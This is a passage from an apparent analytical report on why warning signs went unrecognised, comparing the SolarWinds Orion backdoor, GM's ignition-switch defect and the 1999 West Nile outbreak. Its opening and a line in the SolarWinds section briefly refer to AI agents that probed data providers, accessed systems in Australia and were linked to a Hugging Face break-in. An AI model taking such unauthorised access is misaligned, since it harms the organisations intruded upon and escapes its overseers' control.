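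The first wait was recognition delay at OpenAI. The second came after OpenAI had found the access, and OpenAI may have spent some of it working out what the agent had done, which a government would reasonably want to know. It is unclear whether anyone in Australia noticed the access before September 10. If nobody did, the Australian authorities' recognition delay covered both waits, a total of 84 days, and ended because OpenAI told them.

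## SolarWinds, 2020: separate victims see parts of one espionage campaign

In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. SolarWinds unknowingly distributed the update to thousands of customers, and the intruders used the backdoor to spy on a small number of them. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

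Like the data providers that agents probed in 2026, each victim could see only its own machines. Three organisations noticed the intruders between May and October, and two of them told SolarWinds, but nobody found the shared source until December.

The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' network since as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). They first tested harmless code in Orion, then began inserting malicious code in February 2020. Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June. WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that SolarWinds presented the release as bug fixes and improvements to stability and performance.

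Once installed, the malicious file did nothing for about two weeks, so an administrator who watched the new software closely for its first few days would have seen nothing odd. After the two weeks, the file gathered information about the system and connected to the intruders' servers, and the intruders decided whether to go further.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the intruders broke into the systems of fewer than 100. Most recipients therefore had little to notice except some unexplained network traffic.

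### May and June: a trial server at the Justice Department

Much of the public detail about the first sighting comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2024) by the SEC, the US financial regulator, which accused SolarWinds and its head of information security, Brown, of misleading investors. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The ruling addressed whether the claims were adequate in law, so it doesn't show that the internal messages quoted in the complaint are false, though the SEC chose which messages to quote.

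The complaint calls the victim "Agency A" but quotes testimony in which Brown calls the agency DOJ. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) identifies it more specifically as the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. The agency installed Orion on trial in May 2020 to decide whether to buy it. It saw the software contacting websites for no purpose it could identify and asked SolarWinds in June to investigate.

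SolarWinds traced the connections to Orion's BusinessLayer component, which was trying to send a website information about the network it was on. This was close to the right answer, but the company also found that the intruders were imitating Orion's normal communications. Brown testified that the traffic looked like it came from additional software on the customer's machine that was targeting SolarWinds. By July 1 he thought that either the intruder had already been on the customer's system or attackers were studying Orion for use in larger attacks. In the SEC's account, neither possibility was that SolarWinds had shipped the malicious code itself.

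On June 18, a SolarWinds employee asked a colleague whether there had been other incidents like this one, worried that some had gone unnoticed. The colleague knew of none but had the same worry. SolarWinds still scored the incident 0, or minimal, on a scale that ran to 3. Its plan called for at least a 2 if a compromise affected multiple customers and others were susceptible, but nobody had established whether this incident met those conditions. A score of 2 would have obliged staff to tell the chief executive.

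The investigation did not identify a root cause, but it found "numerous" ordinary vulnerabilities in Orion, and employees complained that fixing them all would take years. In September an engineering manager asked Brown and others to accept the risk of older flaws because there were too many to fix. These repairs may have displaced the search for the cause, because a known flaw is easier to act on than strange traffic at one trial customer. The SEC does not claim that they did.

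### July: a think tank's email

The security firm Volexity had dealt with the same intruder three times at one US think tank. In the first incident, according to its report *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), Volexity found tools that had let the intruder stay hidden for several years. After Volexity removed the intruder, it returned through a flaw in the think tank's email server and used a stolen key to bypass the second step of the login. The third intrusion, in June and July 2020, came through Orion.

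In July, Volexity noticed suspicious administrative commands on the email system and found that the intruder had been exporting particular people's messages. It inferred that the intruder had probably entered through the Orion server but could not tell whether this was through an unknown flaw or by some other method. The affected machines had restarted several times before Volexity began work, which destroyed much of the evidence in their memory. The firm concluded that it was "not in a position to report the circumstances surrounding the breach to SolarWinds".

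That standard is reasonable for accusing a supplier, but very demanding for asking it a question. The think tank's repeated breaches may also have made Orion seem less important. Steven Adair, Volexity's president, said in BloombergQuint's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* that the firm kept removing the hackers, only to see them return through a new vulnerability. A team used to this could easily have seen Orion as the latest way a stubborn intruder had got into one organisation.

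### October: a blocked download

The next victim to notice was Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Its chief executive wrote that December that someone had tried to download Cobalt Strike, an attack-simulation tool that intruders also use, onto one of the company's Orion servers (Palo Alto Networks, 2020). The company's own software blocked the attempt. Staff isolated the server, investigated, and added the warning signs they found to products that customers used. "We thought this was an isolated incident," he wrote.

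He gave no date for the attempt, but it is almost certainly the incident that the SEC says a "Cybersecurity Firm B" reported to SolarWinds in October 2020. Holland & Knight name Palo Alto Networks as the other customer that reported suspicious Orion activity to SolarWinds that year. The SEC says the BusinessLayer downloaded a malicious file, whereas Palo Alto Networks says the attempt failed. Either way, Palo Alto Networks believed it had dealt with the intrusion, so it had less reason to keep investigating.

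SolarWinds' staff quickly recognised the resemblance to the Justice Department case. The new case was described as "similar" in an email of October 14, which Brown received two days later. Employees noted that in both cases the BusinessLayer had contacted websites it had no ordinary reason to contact.

SolarWinds now had reports of two of the three sightings and was best placed to inspect how Orion was built, but it still did not find the cause. The SEC also alleges, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2023), that a customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen similar activity and an employee denied it, then wrote in a message that he had "lied". If this is accurate, the employee's false answer supported the wrong explanation.

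In the first half of 2020, attackers also struck at least nine firms that used SolarWinds products to manage other companies' computers, each time with correct login details on the first attempt. Some SolarWinds employees suspected a breach of the company's own systems but could not confirm it. The SEC treats these attacks as further warnings, but they may have had a separate cause, since they included ransomware, which spies trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to use.

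### November: FireEye's unfamiliar phone

FireEye sold security software and owned Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions. The journalist Kim Zetter says in her talk *Sun Stroke* that FireEye's discovery of the attack began in November 2020, when a Mandiant analyst looked into a routine security alert that many others would have ignored.

Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive at the time, later described the alert in interviews. Employees who logged in remotely had to confirm their identity with a phone, and security staff noticed a second phone registered to one employee's account. They asked the employee, who had not registered it.

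People get new phones all the time, so the alert had an obvious harmless explanation. But that explanation was unusually easy to test, because staff could ask the one person who knew the answer. The Justice Department could not explain its odd traffic just by asking someone.

Removing the phone and resetting the employee's password would have dealt with the immediate problem, but FireEye kept asking how the intruder had obtained the login. Investigators usually trace a stolen login back to the machine it was taken from, then to whatever gave the intruder access to that machine. Mandia told US senators in February 2021 that the earliest traces led to an Orion server. Having found no earlier evidence, his staff took the Orion software apart and found the malicious code inside a genuine update.

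Mandiant notified SolarWinds on December 12, according to Holland & Knight. FireEye published its findings the next day, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive requiring federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems.

FireEye kept investigating after containment, which clearly distinguishes it from Palo Alto Networks but less clearly from Volexity and SolarWinds, which had also looked for the way in. The more important difference may be that FireEye treated Orion itself as a possible source and examined its code, whereas SolarWinds, by the SEC's account, was looking for an attacker misusing Orion. FireEye also had expert analysts, control of its own servers and a strong motive, because the intruders had stolen tools it used to test clients' defences, as SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US* reports.

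### From each sighting to disclosure

The table counts days to December 13, 2020, when FireEye made the compromised update public. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Who noticed | When | When SolarWinds heard | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | May | June | 196 to 226 |
| Volexity, at the think tank | July | Not before disclosure, as far as is known | 135 to 165 |
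| Palo Alto Networks | October, by the 14th | October, by the 14th | 60 to 73 |
| FireEye | November | December 12 | 13 to 42 |

The recognition delay was roughly six and a half to seven and a half months, counting from May. Counting from Volexity's first encounter with the intruder in late 2019 makes it about a year, but that figure measures how long it took to understand the intruder's activities as a whole. No one could have found the malicious update in 2019, because its code did not yet exist and the update came out the following spring.

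### What the victims could have compared

Two of the victims shared what they saw with the supplier, but this did not expose the campaign. The two had no contact with each other or with Volexity.

Orion was the obvious thing they had in common. All three could have recognised this, but on its own it was weak evidence, because a server that monitors a whole network is a natural target for anyone already inside. CISA also investigated related cases where the intruder's methods looked the same but the victim didn't have Orion or showed no sign that anyone had exploited it. A larger pool of reports might therefore have made Orion look less like the common cause.

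The web addresses were much better evidence. Volexity's records from July showed the think tank's Orion server looking up names ending in avsvmcloud.com, and some replies directed it to freescanonline.com. FireEye's list of warning signs, published in December, included both domains. Such a match is hard to explain as coincidence, as was the match on the server name that helped link OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

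Victims could have missed the shared domain. Volexity describes the lookups as "DGA-style", meaning that software generates the names automatically. Two victims who compared complete names might have found none in common, even though the names ended the same way. The names also contained "appsync-api" and "us-west-2", which look like parts of an ordinary cloud service's address. The Justice Department's server probably contacted the same domain, but the SEC's account of that incident does not name the websites the server contacted.

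Volexity could have shared more than the addresses it saw at the think tank. In July the intruders had accidentally left their control servers open to requests from anyone. The servers responded with particular lines of technical information in an order that only a handful of servers on the internet shared. Volexity searched for that pattern and found nine server addresses, which held security certificates for nine domains. The intruders later closed the gap. Volexity believes they had bought several of the domains second-hand, which would help them get past security tools that treat newly registered ones as suspicious. With the list, another organisation could still have searched its logs for the domain names.

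Matching incidents by the intruder's identity would have been less useful. Volexity found no link between the intruder and any publicly known group, and MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* lists four names that the industry initially used for the same intruder.

The events of December are a fairly good test of whether the technical identifiers were enough to link the incidents. Volexity published its match with the July incident on December 14, a day after FireEye's findings appeared. Palo Alto Networks reinterpreted its blocked download when it learned of the compromised update on December 13. Both companies had adequate records of their own incidents, but by then they also knew that the update was the source, which made it much easier to see what to compare.

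An earlier list would also have reached organisations while they still had the relevant logs. GAO found that some federal agencies kept logs for 90 days, some for 180, and others not at all. An agency that kept logs for 90 days could have searched back to May 2 if it had received Volexity's list on July 31. By December 13, it could search back only to September 14.

The main reason for doubt is that SolarWinds already had two similar reports in October. Its staff noticed the similarity but did not find the malicious code in the 59 days between the October 14 email and Mandiant's notice. A third report might not have helped either. But Volexity's report would have added specific domains. If the Justice Department had found one of them in its own logs, "an intruder on the customer's system" would have become a poor explanation. The department was only trying Orion out, whereas the think tank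 had an intruder with a long history there. Finding the same rare domain on both Orion servers would have been a strong reason to examine the software itself in detail.

Sharing information in July would therefore probably have improved the chances of an earlier discovery. It would have come too late to stop the distribution of compromised updates, the last of which had been available in early June, but it could still have shortened the spying. At the think tank, the intruders began moving from the Orion server to other machines only in late July.

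## The General Motors ignition switch: a safety defect filed as a convenience problem

General Motors (GM) had most of the relevant evidence in its own files, unlike the victims of the SolarWinds campaign, who could not see one another's records. GM's staff still took nearly eight years to connect a weak ignition switch with airbags that failed to open.

In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the affected cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) mainly blamed misunderstanding, divided responsibility and a lack of urgency. The other detailed account is a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM admitted those facts in an agreement under which prosecutors suspended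 criminal charges. The statement gives more dates and is harsher about the last two years.

### A key that turned too easily

A spring inside the switch pressed a small plunger into place to hold the key in the Run position. GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from Run to Accessory, which powers the radio but not the engine. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the axis, so if a driver's knee pushes the key 3 centimetres from the axis, a switch that just meets the specification turns at 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. A switch that needs only half the torque turns at half that force. A heavy key ring also applies torque, especially if it hangs from a long slot in the key, where it can slide outwards and gain leverage.

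When the switch slipped out of Run, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that controls the airbags also shut down, so a car could lose power on the road and then crash with no working airbags.

The supplier repeatedly scored the switch "Not OK" in tests in 2001 and early 2002. The GM engineer in charge of it wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. The switch went into the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

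### What the label changed

Drivers complained almost immediately. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Engineers correctly traced the stalls to the switch but misjudged how much they mattered. Valukas, quoted in GM Authority (2014), wrote that staff treated the problem as one of "customer convenience", meaning "something annoying but not particularly problematic".

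Like OpenAI's separate categories for safety and security incidents, GM's label for a problem determined who dealt with it. GM's Product Investigations group was supposed to investigate suspected safety defects and then pass them through a series of committees to three vice presidents, who decided on recalls. By law, GM had to report a safety defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days of identifying it. Convenience problems had no such deadline. They went to committees that considered changes to cars in production and could reject a change because it cost too much.

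GM opened its first engineering inquiry into the stalls in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 without action. Engineers considered strengthening the switch or changing the key, but decided that no fix was "an acceptable business case". GM turned down one change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that staff focused on cost because they did not understand that the stalls were a safety defect. The Cobalt's performance manager did object, because he thought that losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous, though he was not thinking about airbags either. He thought GM should fix the problem whatever it cost, but his colleagues disagreed.

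One of the committees, VAPIR, should have been well placed to think of them. Its engineers came from across the vehicle's systems so that they would notice when a problem in one part affected another. On March 1, 2005, it received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. A group comparing cheap remedies for a nuisance has little reason to list everything that loses power in a stall.

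The problem was still classified as a convenience issue after it reached the safety staff. In June 2005, two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn the car off. That summer, Product Investigations took the problem to the first meeting in the recall process, where the decision-makers concluded that it was not a safety concern. After that, anyone who looked up the problem would have found that the safety staff had already considered it.

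GM instead advised dealers to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, and later offered an insert that turned the key's slot into a hole. Only about 430 customers received the insert between 2005 and 2014. The case went through six engineering inquiries in about five years. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees".

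### Stalls in one file, airbags in another

Valukas attributes the missed connection to staff failing to understand "how the car was built", as quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. This is true of the people who worked on the stalls, but internal documents show that some other GM employees understood by 2001 that turning the key to Accessory or Off would disable the airbags. GM's 2005 notices to dealers also warned of a loss of electrical systems, but nobody handling the stalls seems to have asked which systems.

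People who examined the crashes, by contrast, saw an unopened airbag and had to work out whether the car had stalled first. Many of the deaths also involved alcohol or misused seatbelts, which Fortune (2014) says made the accident reports confusing. The Ion's airbag module could not record anything after the car lost power, so investigators learned nothing from its crash data. The Cobalt's module did record the key's position, which was Accessory or Off in several fatal crashes.

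The way GM filed reports separated the evidence further. One of its databases could list the defect under airbags, electrical, engine, steering or brakes, and staff could not search that database for records containing both "stall" and "airbag". The death and injury reports GM sent to NHTSA had no code for the ignition switch. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) points out that GM coded the component in one fatal crash as "Unknown" and in another as "Engine and Engine Cooling". Anyone counting reports by component would have seen several small problems.

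### The trooper's report and the regulator

People outside GM were the first to link the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In October 2006, two teenagers died in Wisconsin when their 2005 Cobalt crashed and its airbags did not open. Keith Young, a state trooper, examined the car and reported in February 2007 that the switch appeared to have been in the Accessory position, "preventing the airbags from deploying".

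Young also shared his findings with a team from Indiana University that was investigating the crash for NHTSA. According to Lincoln Daily News, the team searched NHTSA's database and found at least six complaints of the switch cutting off the engine. Its April 2007 report cited these complaints and GM's notice to dealers, and suggested that the key's position had disabled the airbags. GM's investigators reached the same conclusion five years later.

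GM had the trooper's report too. According to NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'*, Valukas wrote that the report had been in GM's files since 2007 but that the company did not learn of it until his investigation. "The company" must have meant the people investigating the defect, because someone at GM had handled the report. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that GM sent it to NHTSA in June 2007, and that two NHTSA employees reviewed it without noting the connection.

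NHTSA was already concerned about the airbags and had questioned GM about them that spring. In September 2007, one of its division chiefs proposed a formal investigation. By then the agency had two special crash investigations, 29 complaints and four deaths on record, according to The Safety Record's *Markey Calls for NHTSA Transparency*. The agency declined because the GM cars did not stand out from similar models in the number of complaints, as HeraldNet's *House panel* reports. Comparing complaint rates is a sensible way to choose among many investigations, but it tests only whether a model fails unusually often. The Indiana report proposed a specific cause, which NHTSA could have tested by checking the recorded key positions in a few crashes.

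The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blames the agency's failures on information silos and a poor understanding of modern airbags. Democrats on the committee replied that GM had the same information as NHTSA and "knew much, much more", according to Fleet Management Weekly. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make NHTSA's failure more excusable.

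### From the lawyers to the salvage yard

In 2007 GM assigned an engineer who worked with its lawyers to track Cobalt crashes in which airbags had failed to open. Two years later, the supplier of the airbag module told GM staff that one of two possible explanations for a fatal crash was that the power mode had been recorded as Off. By early 2011, lawyers handling claims knew that several cases involved some "anomaly" in the switch. They worried that Product Investigations was neglecting it and took the unusual step of calling a meeting for July 27, 2011.

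The investigator assigned after that meeting had made little progress by March 2012. He and his colleagues went to a salvage yard to look for the electrical fault he suspected. There, an engineer noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, and the group bought scales for weighing fish from a local bait shop to measure the force needed to turn it. One of them, an electrical engineer, then found the old complaints and the 2005 notice to dealers. The next day he told his boss that the switch was probably why the airbags had failed. He made this connection after years of separate inquiries, but only about a day after someone working on the airbags had handled the switch.

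The investigator kept looking for other causes until May 22, 2012, when a second visit with better equipment confirmed that most of the older switches were below specification. Because GM ran no further tests of other explanations, that is a reasonable date to use for recognition. The table shows the time from each signal to that date and to the first recall on February 7, 2014. The lags are approximate because some dates are known only to the month.

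| Date | Signal | To recognition | To first recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | GM's pre-production report notes weak plunger force | 10 years 10 months | 12 years 7 months |
| July 2004 | Ion driver dies after airbags fail to open | 7 years 10 months | 9 years 7 months |
| November 2004 | Engineers open first inquiry into stalls | 7 years 6 months | 9 years 3 months |
| July 2005 | Cobalt records "Accessory" in a fatal crash | 6 years 10 months | 8 years 7 months |
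| February 2007 | Trooper links the switch to the airbags | 5 years 3 months | 7 years |
| April 2007 | Indiana University team makes the same link | 5 years 1 month | 6 years 10 months |
| May 2009 | Module supplier reports power mode "Off" | 3 years | 4 years 9 months |
| July 2011 | Lawyers meet Product Investigations | 10 months | 2 years 6 months |

The July 2001 report is the earliest record, but it described a weak part before anyone had crashed. It is probably fairer to measure recognition delay from July 2004, because by then GM had evidence of both the weak switch and an airbag that had failed to open.

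### A new switch with the old number

The investigators were also puzzled because the failures seemed limited to 2005 to 2007 model-year Cobalts. When a fault affects only older cars, engineers usually list what changed in the newer ones and look for the cause among those changes. They rely on part numbers to make the list.

In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a replacement with a longer plunger and much greater torque. Against GM's accepted practice, he kept the old part number. The two switches also looked identical from the outside, so the switch seemed not to have changed. This hid the repair and made the switch look like a poor explanation for the difference between model years, although it was the correct one.

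Measurements in May 2012 showed that torque had risen during the 2007 model year, but the investigators still could not explain why. They asked the switch engineer about changes to the part, and he denied any relevant ones. They could have found a March 2007 note from a separate inquiry into the Ion, recording that he had increased the plunger's force. They could also have taken apart an old switch and a new one.

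An engineer working for a plaintiff made that comparison. A woman had died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed, and her family's lawyer was suing GM. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) reports that tests of junkyard switches revealed a change in torque that GM had not documented for the plaintiffs. On April 29, 2013, the lawyer showed the switch engineer x-ray photographs of two switches. The plunger in the one from the crashed car was much shorter. The switch engineer again denied knowing of a change. The next day he took apart two switches himself and saw the difference.

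### Twenty months from recognition to recall

After May 2012, the delay was in responding to the problem rather than recognizing it. GM staff met occasionally to discuss the best remedy and how many cars to recall, but kept the case out of the formal recall process. After the x-rays, GM hired its own expert, and the investigator understood that he should pause his work until the expert had finished. The expert confirmed the change by July 2013. In the meantime, a 23-year-old man had died in Quebec after his 2007 Cobalt left the road. The key was recorded in the Accessory position, and the driver's airbag had not deployed.

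The case finally entered the recall process on November 5, 2013, and GM took 87 days from then to reach a decision. On November 7, GM staff had told NHTSA that the company took an average of 13 days from that stage to a decision.

The first recall covered 619,122 Cobalts and Pontiac G5s, according to NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014). It left out the Ion, which had the same switch and was involved in the earliest of the deaths described in the statement of facts. Some staff later attributed the omission to a mistake in collecting data on Ion crashes. GM added the Ion and three other models on February 25 after press criticism, and by March the recalls covered more than two million cars.

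GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch and later acknowledged 15. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that by September 2015 GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, had accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. GM's count is lower partly because it included only crashes in which the switch may have contributed to an airbag failure. The fund's total leaves out any death for which nobody filed a claim.

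### Misunderstanding or concealment

GM said in a press release the day it published the Valukas report that Valukas had found "no conspiracy or cover-up". The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the report "an elaborate whitewash" and complained that it ignored 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries in the recalled models that GM itself had sent to NHTSA. Valukas was also not independent of GM, since his firm already worked for the company and he later represented it in the 2015 agreement with prosecutors.

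Misunderstanding still explains most of the delay before 2012. GM publicly acknowledged in June 2005 that a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key, which would be strange to announce if its executives knew that this also disabled the airbags. The performance manager's objection also suggests misunderstanding, because he was arguing that the switch was dangerous and would surely have mentioned the airbags if he had thought of them.

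But some people did hide things. The manager who oversaw GM's notices to dealers had the word "stall" removed from the 2005 version to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the notice. Fortune's writer saw the unchanged part number as evidence of deliberate fraud by the switch engineer, who said in 2013 that he did not recall authorising the change to the switch. Neither act shows that the person responsible knew about the airbags. A manager can hide what he considers a minor problem, and colleagues without that information may not realise it is a major one.

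Misunderstanding is a much weaker explanation for the 20-month delay after May 2012. GM admitted that staff who knew of the defect kept it from NHTSA while they prepared the recall, and that some gave the regulator misleading presentations about how promptly GM dealt with defects. Some wanted enough parts and a complete explanation before alarming customers. That concern was real, but GM could have immediately warned owners to remove everything but the key from their key rings, advice it had been giving dealers since 2005.

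The Center for Auto Safety also rejects the idea that GM needed to discover the airbag connection. It argues that stalling is dangerous enough by itself and has been the subject of over 300 safety recalls. If so, GM knew all it needed to by 2005, and the next nine years were a delay in acting. In 2005 GM could still dispute that stalling was a safety issue, since NHTSA itself agreed that it was not necessarily one. That became much harder after March 2010, when GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering alone was a safety defect. The weak switch caused the same loss, but GM did not recall the cars for it until almost four years later.

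## West Nile virus in New York, 1999: sick people and dead birds investigated separately

Unlike GM, health officials in New York City in 1999 acted on a diagnosis the day they received it, but it was wrong. They believed people in Queens had St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease found in much of the United States. The cause was West Nile virus, which nobody had found in the Western Hemisphere before. The virus was also killing thousands of birds, and other people were investigating those deaths separately.

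Officials eventually confirmed 62 human cases, seven of them fatal. GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000) gives the fullest chronology, but some of its dates are approximate because it relies partly on officials' memories.

### A telephone call from Queens

Between August 12 and August 20, Flushing Hospital in Queens admitted four elderly patients who developed neurological symptoms. On August 20 Deborah Asnis, its chief of infectious diseases, noticed that colleagues had recently drawn an unusual number of spinal fluid samples to test for meningitis (inflammation of the brain's lining) or encephalitis (inflammation of the brain). The hospital normally did this two or three times a year. Several patients also had an odd pattern of muscle weakness. On August 23 she telephoned the city's health department and, according to *A 20-year historical review of West Nile virus since its initial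 emergence*, reported two cases.

*Expect the Unexpected* (2000), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, points out that routine reporting missed the outbreak even though doctors already had to report encephalitis. Routine reporting depends on doctors sending in individual cases. Different doctors had first seen these patients, and a single case of encephalitis is not very alarming, since doctors never identify a specific cause for most cases. Asnis could see a cluster because she reviewed the patients together. She could also describe their age and weakness by telephone, details that a count of cases would leave out. The earliest known human case, from August 2, went unreported until investigators looked back after identifying the virus.

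Asnis's call was useful even though she did not have the right diagnosis. She raised the possibility of botulism, a form of food poisoning, and the official who answered doubted it but sent an epidemiologist anyway. By contrast, Volexity could not establish how the intruder had got in, so it did not contact SolarWinds in 2020.

Asnis called again on August 27 because her patients were not responding to treatment. Two officials visited the next day, and on Sunday, August 29, the department telephoned other hospitals and found three more suspected cases. One official told GAO that investigators might have found the virus about a week earlier with better case reporting and data on past levels of encephalitis.

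### What the antibody test measured

The investigators suspected mosquitoes before they had a diagnosis. Many of the patients had spent evenings outdoors, and on August 31 a field team found mosquito larvae in their backyards and neighbourhood. On September 3, eleven days after Asnis's first call, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that patients had tested positive for St. Louis encephalitis.

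The test detected IgM, an antibody the body makes early in an infection, rather than the virus itself. Laboratory staff capture IgM from a patient's blood or spinal fluid, add material from a known virus and measure how much of it the antibodies hold. They then divide that measurement by the one for uninfected blood. A ratio of 3 or more counts as positive.

St. Louis encephalitis virus and West Nile virus are both flaviviruses, which share parts of their outer protein, so antibodies against one can attach to another. *West Nile Virus in the United States* (Roehrig, 2013) gives results for four New York patients with West Nile encephalitis. Their antibody test ratios for St. Louis encephalitis ranged from 4.8 to 5.5, all clearly positive, but their ratios for West Nile were roughly three times as high, from 16.1 to 17.2. Comparing the two sets of results would have made it obvious that West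 Nile was the better match.

CDC first tested only for viruses known in North America. This was sensible, because there were about 30 candidate viruses and most of them occur only in particular regions. CDC's laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, was one of only two or three in the country that had the materials to identify West Nile virus, but it did not use them at first because the positive result for St. Louis encephalitis seemed to explain the illness.

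Roehrig, a scientist at that laboratory, writes that a more specific test also supported the diagnosis, because patients' antibodies blocked St. Louis encephalitis virus but not five others. But GAO's chronology dates the start of this kind of testing to September 8, after the announcement, and describes the St. Louis results as inconclusive on September 17. In any case, the test could not rule out West Nile, which was not among the five other viruses.

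### Facts that did not fit

Meanwhile, the state health department's laboratory repeatedly tested for genetic material from the St. Louis encephalitis virus and found none. These results cast doubt on the diagnosis of St. Louis encephalitis but did not rule it out, because a sample can contain too little virus to detect. CDC also ran a genetic test, but it was so general that it could confirm only that the virus was a flavivirus, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's staff.

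The symptoms were unusual too. *The West Nile Virus outbreak of 1999 in New York* (Asnis, Conetta and colleagues, 2000) describes five patients in one intensive care unit with fever, confusion and weakness, four of whom developed flaccid paralysis. Earlier patients with St. Louis encephalitis had not shown such striking weakness.

The location was also unusual for St. Louis encephalitis. New York City had never recorded a locally acquired case, and the whole state had reported nine in 35 years. Past outbreaks had usually moved north along the Ohio and Mississippi valleys, and there was no national outbreak in 1999. But geography made West Nile virus seem even less likely, because no case had ever been recorded in North America. The location was a reason to test for more viruses, but it didn't indicate which ones.

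### Crows, flamingos and a pathologist

From about mid-June, a veterinarian at a clinic in Queens treated crows with signs of a nervous system disorder. In August a wildlife pathologist at the state's environmental department began receiving dead birds. He examined about 400 that month, looking for poison, fungal infection and bacteria. On August 19 the Bronx Zoo heard that he was finding several causes of death but "no common thread".

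The two investigations nearly came together at the state health department's virology laboratory at the end of August. Around August 30 the wildlife pathologist asked the laboratory to test his birds. It had no materials for testing birds, so it suggested Cornell University, which referred him to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory in Iowa. Samples from the patients at Flushing Hospital arrived at the state laboratory at about the same time.

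Birds were dying at the zoo as well. On September 8 Tracey McNamara, its head of pathology, compared tissue from birds that had died in late August with tissue from birds that had died over the Labor Day weekend. The damage was similar and suggested encephalitis. She suspected that the birds and the people had the same disease. She also feared for her staff, because a colleague had pricked himself with a needle while putting down a dying flamingo.

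McNamara called CDC's Fort Collins laboratory on September 9. A section chief told her the lab was the wrong place for exotic birds and suggested the USDA laboratory. A CDC ecologist was willing to look at the samples, but a colleague told him to speak to the chief first. On September 10, city epidemiologists asked the ecologist whether the bird deaths and human illness could be related, and he said they were probably coincidental.

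The ecologist visited the zoo on September 13 and asked for blood from live birds for his own survey. The zoo's head veterinarian refused because handling might stress or infect the birds, and offered samples from dead ones. The ecologist declined because he was testing live birds.

On September 4, a city epidemiologist also raised a possible connection between the human cases and the dead birds that members of the public had mentioned. Around September 7, the state's public health veterinarian asked colleagues elsewhere whether birds had died during outbreaks of St. Louis encephalitis, and all of them said no.

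CDC took this as evidence that the two outbreaks were unrelated. That follows only if the people had St. Louis encephalitis, which the antibody test had not established. The same observation could equally have been evidence against the diagnosis, since if one virus had caused both outbreaks, it was probably a different one. Officials started from the diagnosis, so they asked whether St. Louis encephalitis could kill birds and didn't ask whether some other virus could infect both people and birds.

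West Nile would still have been hard to guess. Roehrig asked several outside experts about the bird deaths, and none suggested West Nile, because the virus was not known to kill birds either. It had killed geese and storks in Israel in 1998, but nobody had published the findings.

### Why the samples stayed apart

CDC was responsible for human disease, USDA for farm animals and the Department of the Interior for wildlife. None of them was clearly responsible for zoo animals. New York divided the work similarly among its own departments. Officials held daily conference calls about the human outbreak, sometimes with more than 100 people, but did not always include the veterinary side. The head of the city's communicable disease bureau learned only on September 22 that the state's wildlife pathologist had been finding encephalitis in birds.

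These divisions kept the most informative samples from the people best equipped to identify the virus. By mid-September, the USDA laboratory and the Interior Department's wildlife laboratory had each isolated a virus from dead birds and found that it did not match St. Louis encephalitis. Neither had the materials to identify West Nile. The Fort Collins laboratory did, but it had referred McNamara elsewhere.

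On September 16, CDC asked for the virus that USDA had isolated but recommended shipping it after the weekend so that it would not be in transit for days. It arrived on September 21, and by September 23 CDC had identified a "West Nile-like" virus.

If CDC had accepted the birds on September 9, an answer would still have taken more than two days, because someone had to isolate the virus first. USDA isolated it on September 14, four days after receiving the zoo's samples. If CDC had worked at the same speed, it might have identified the virus around September 16, about a week earlier than it did.

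### The inquiries join

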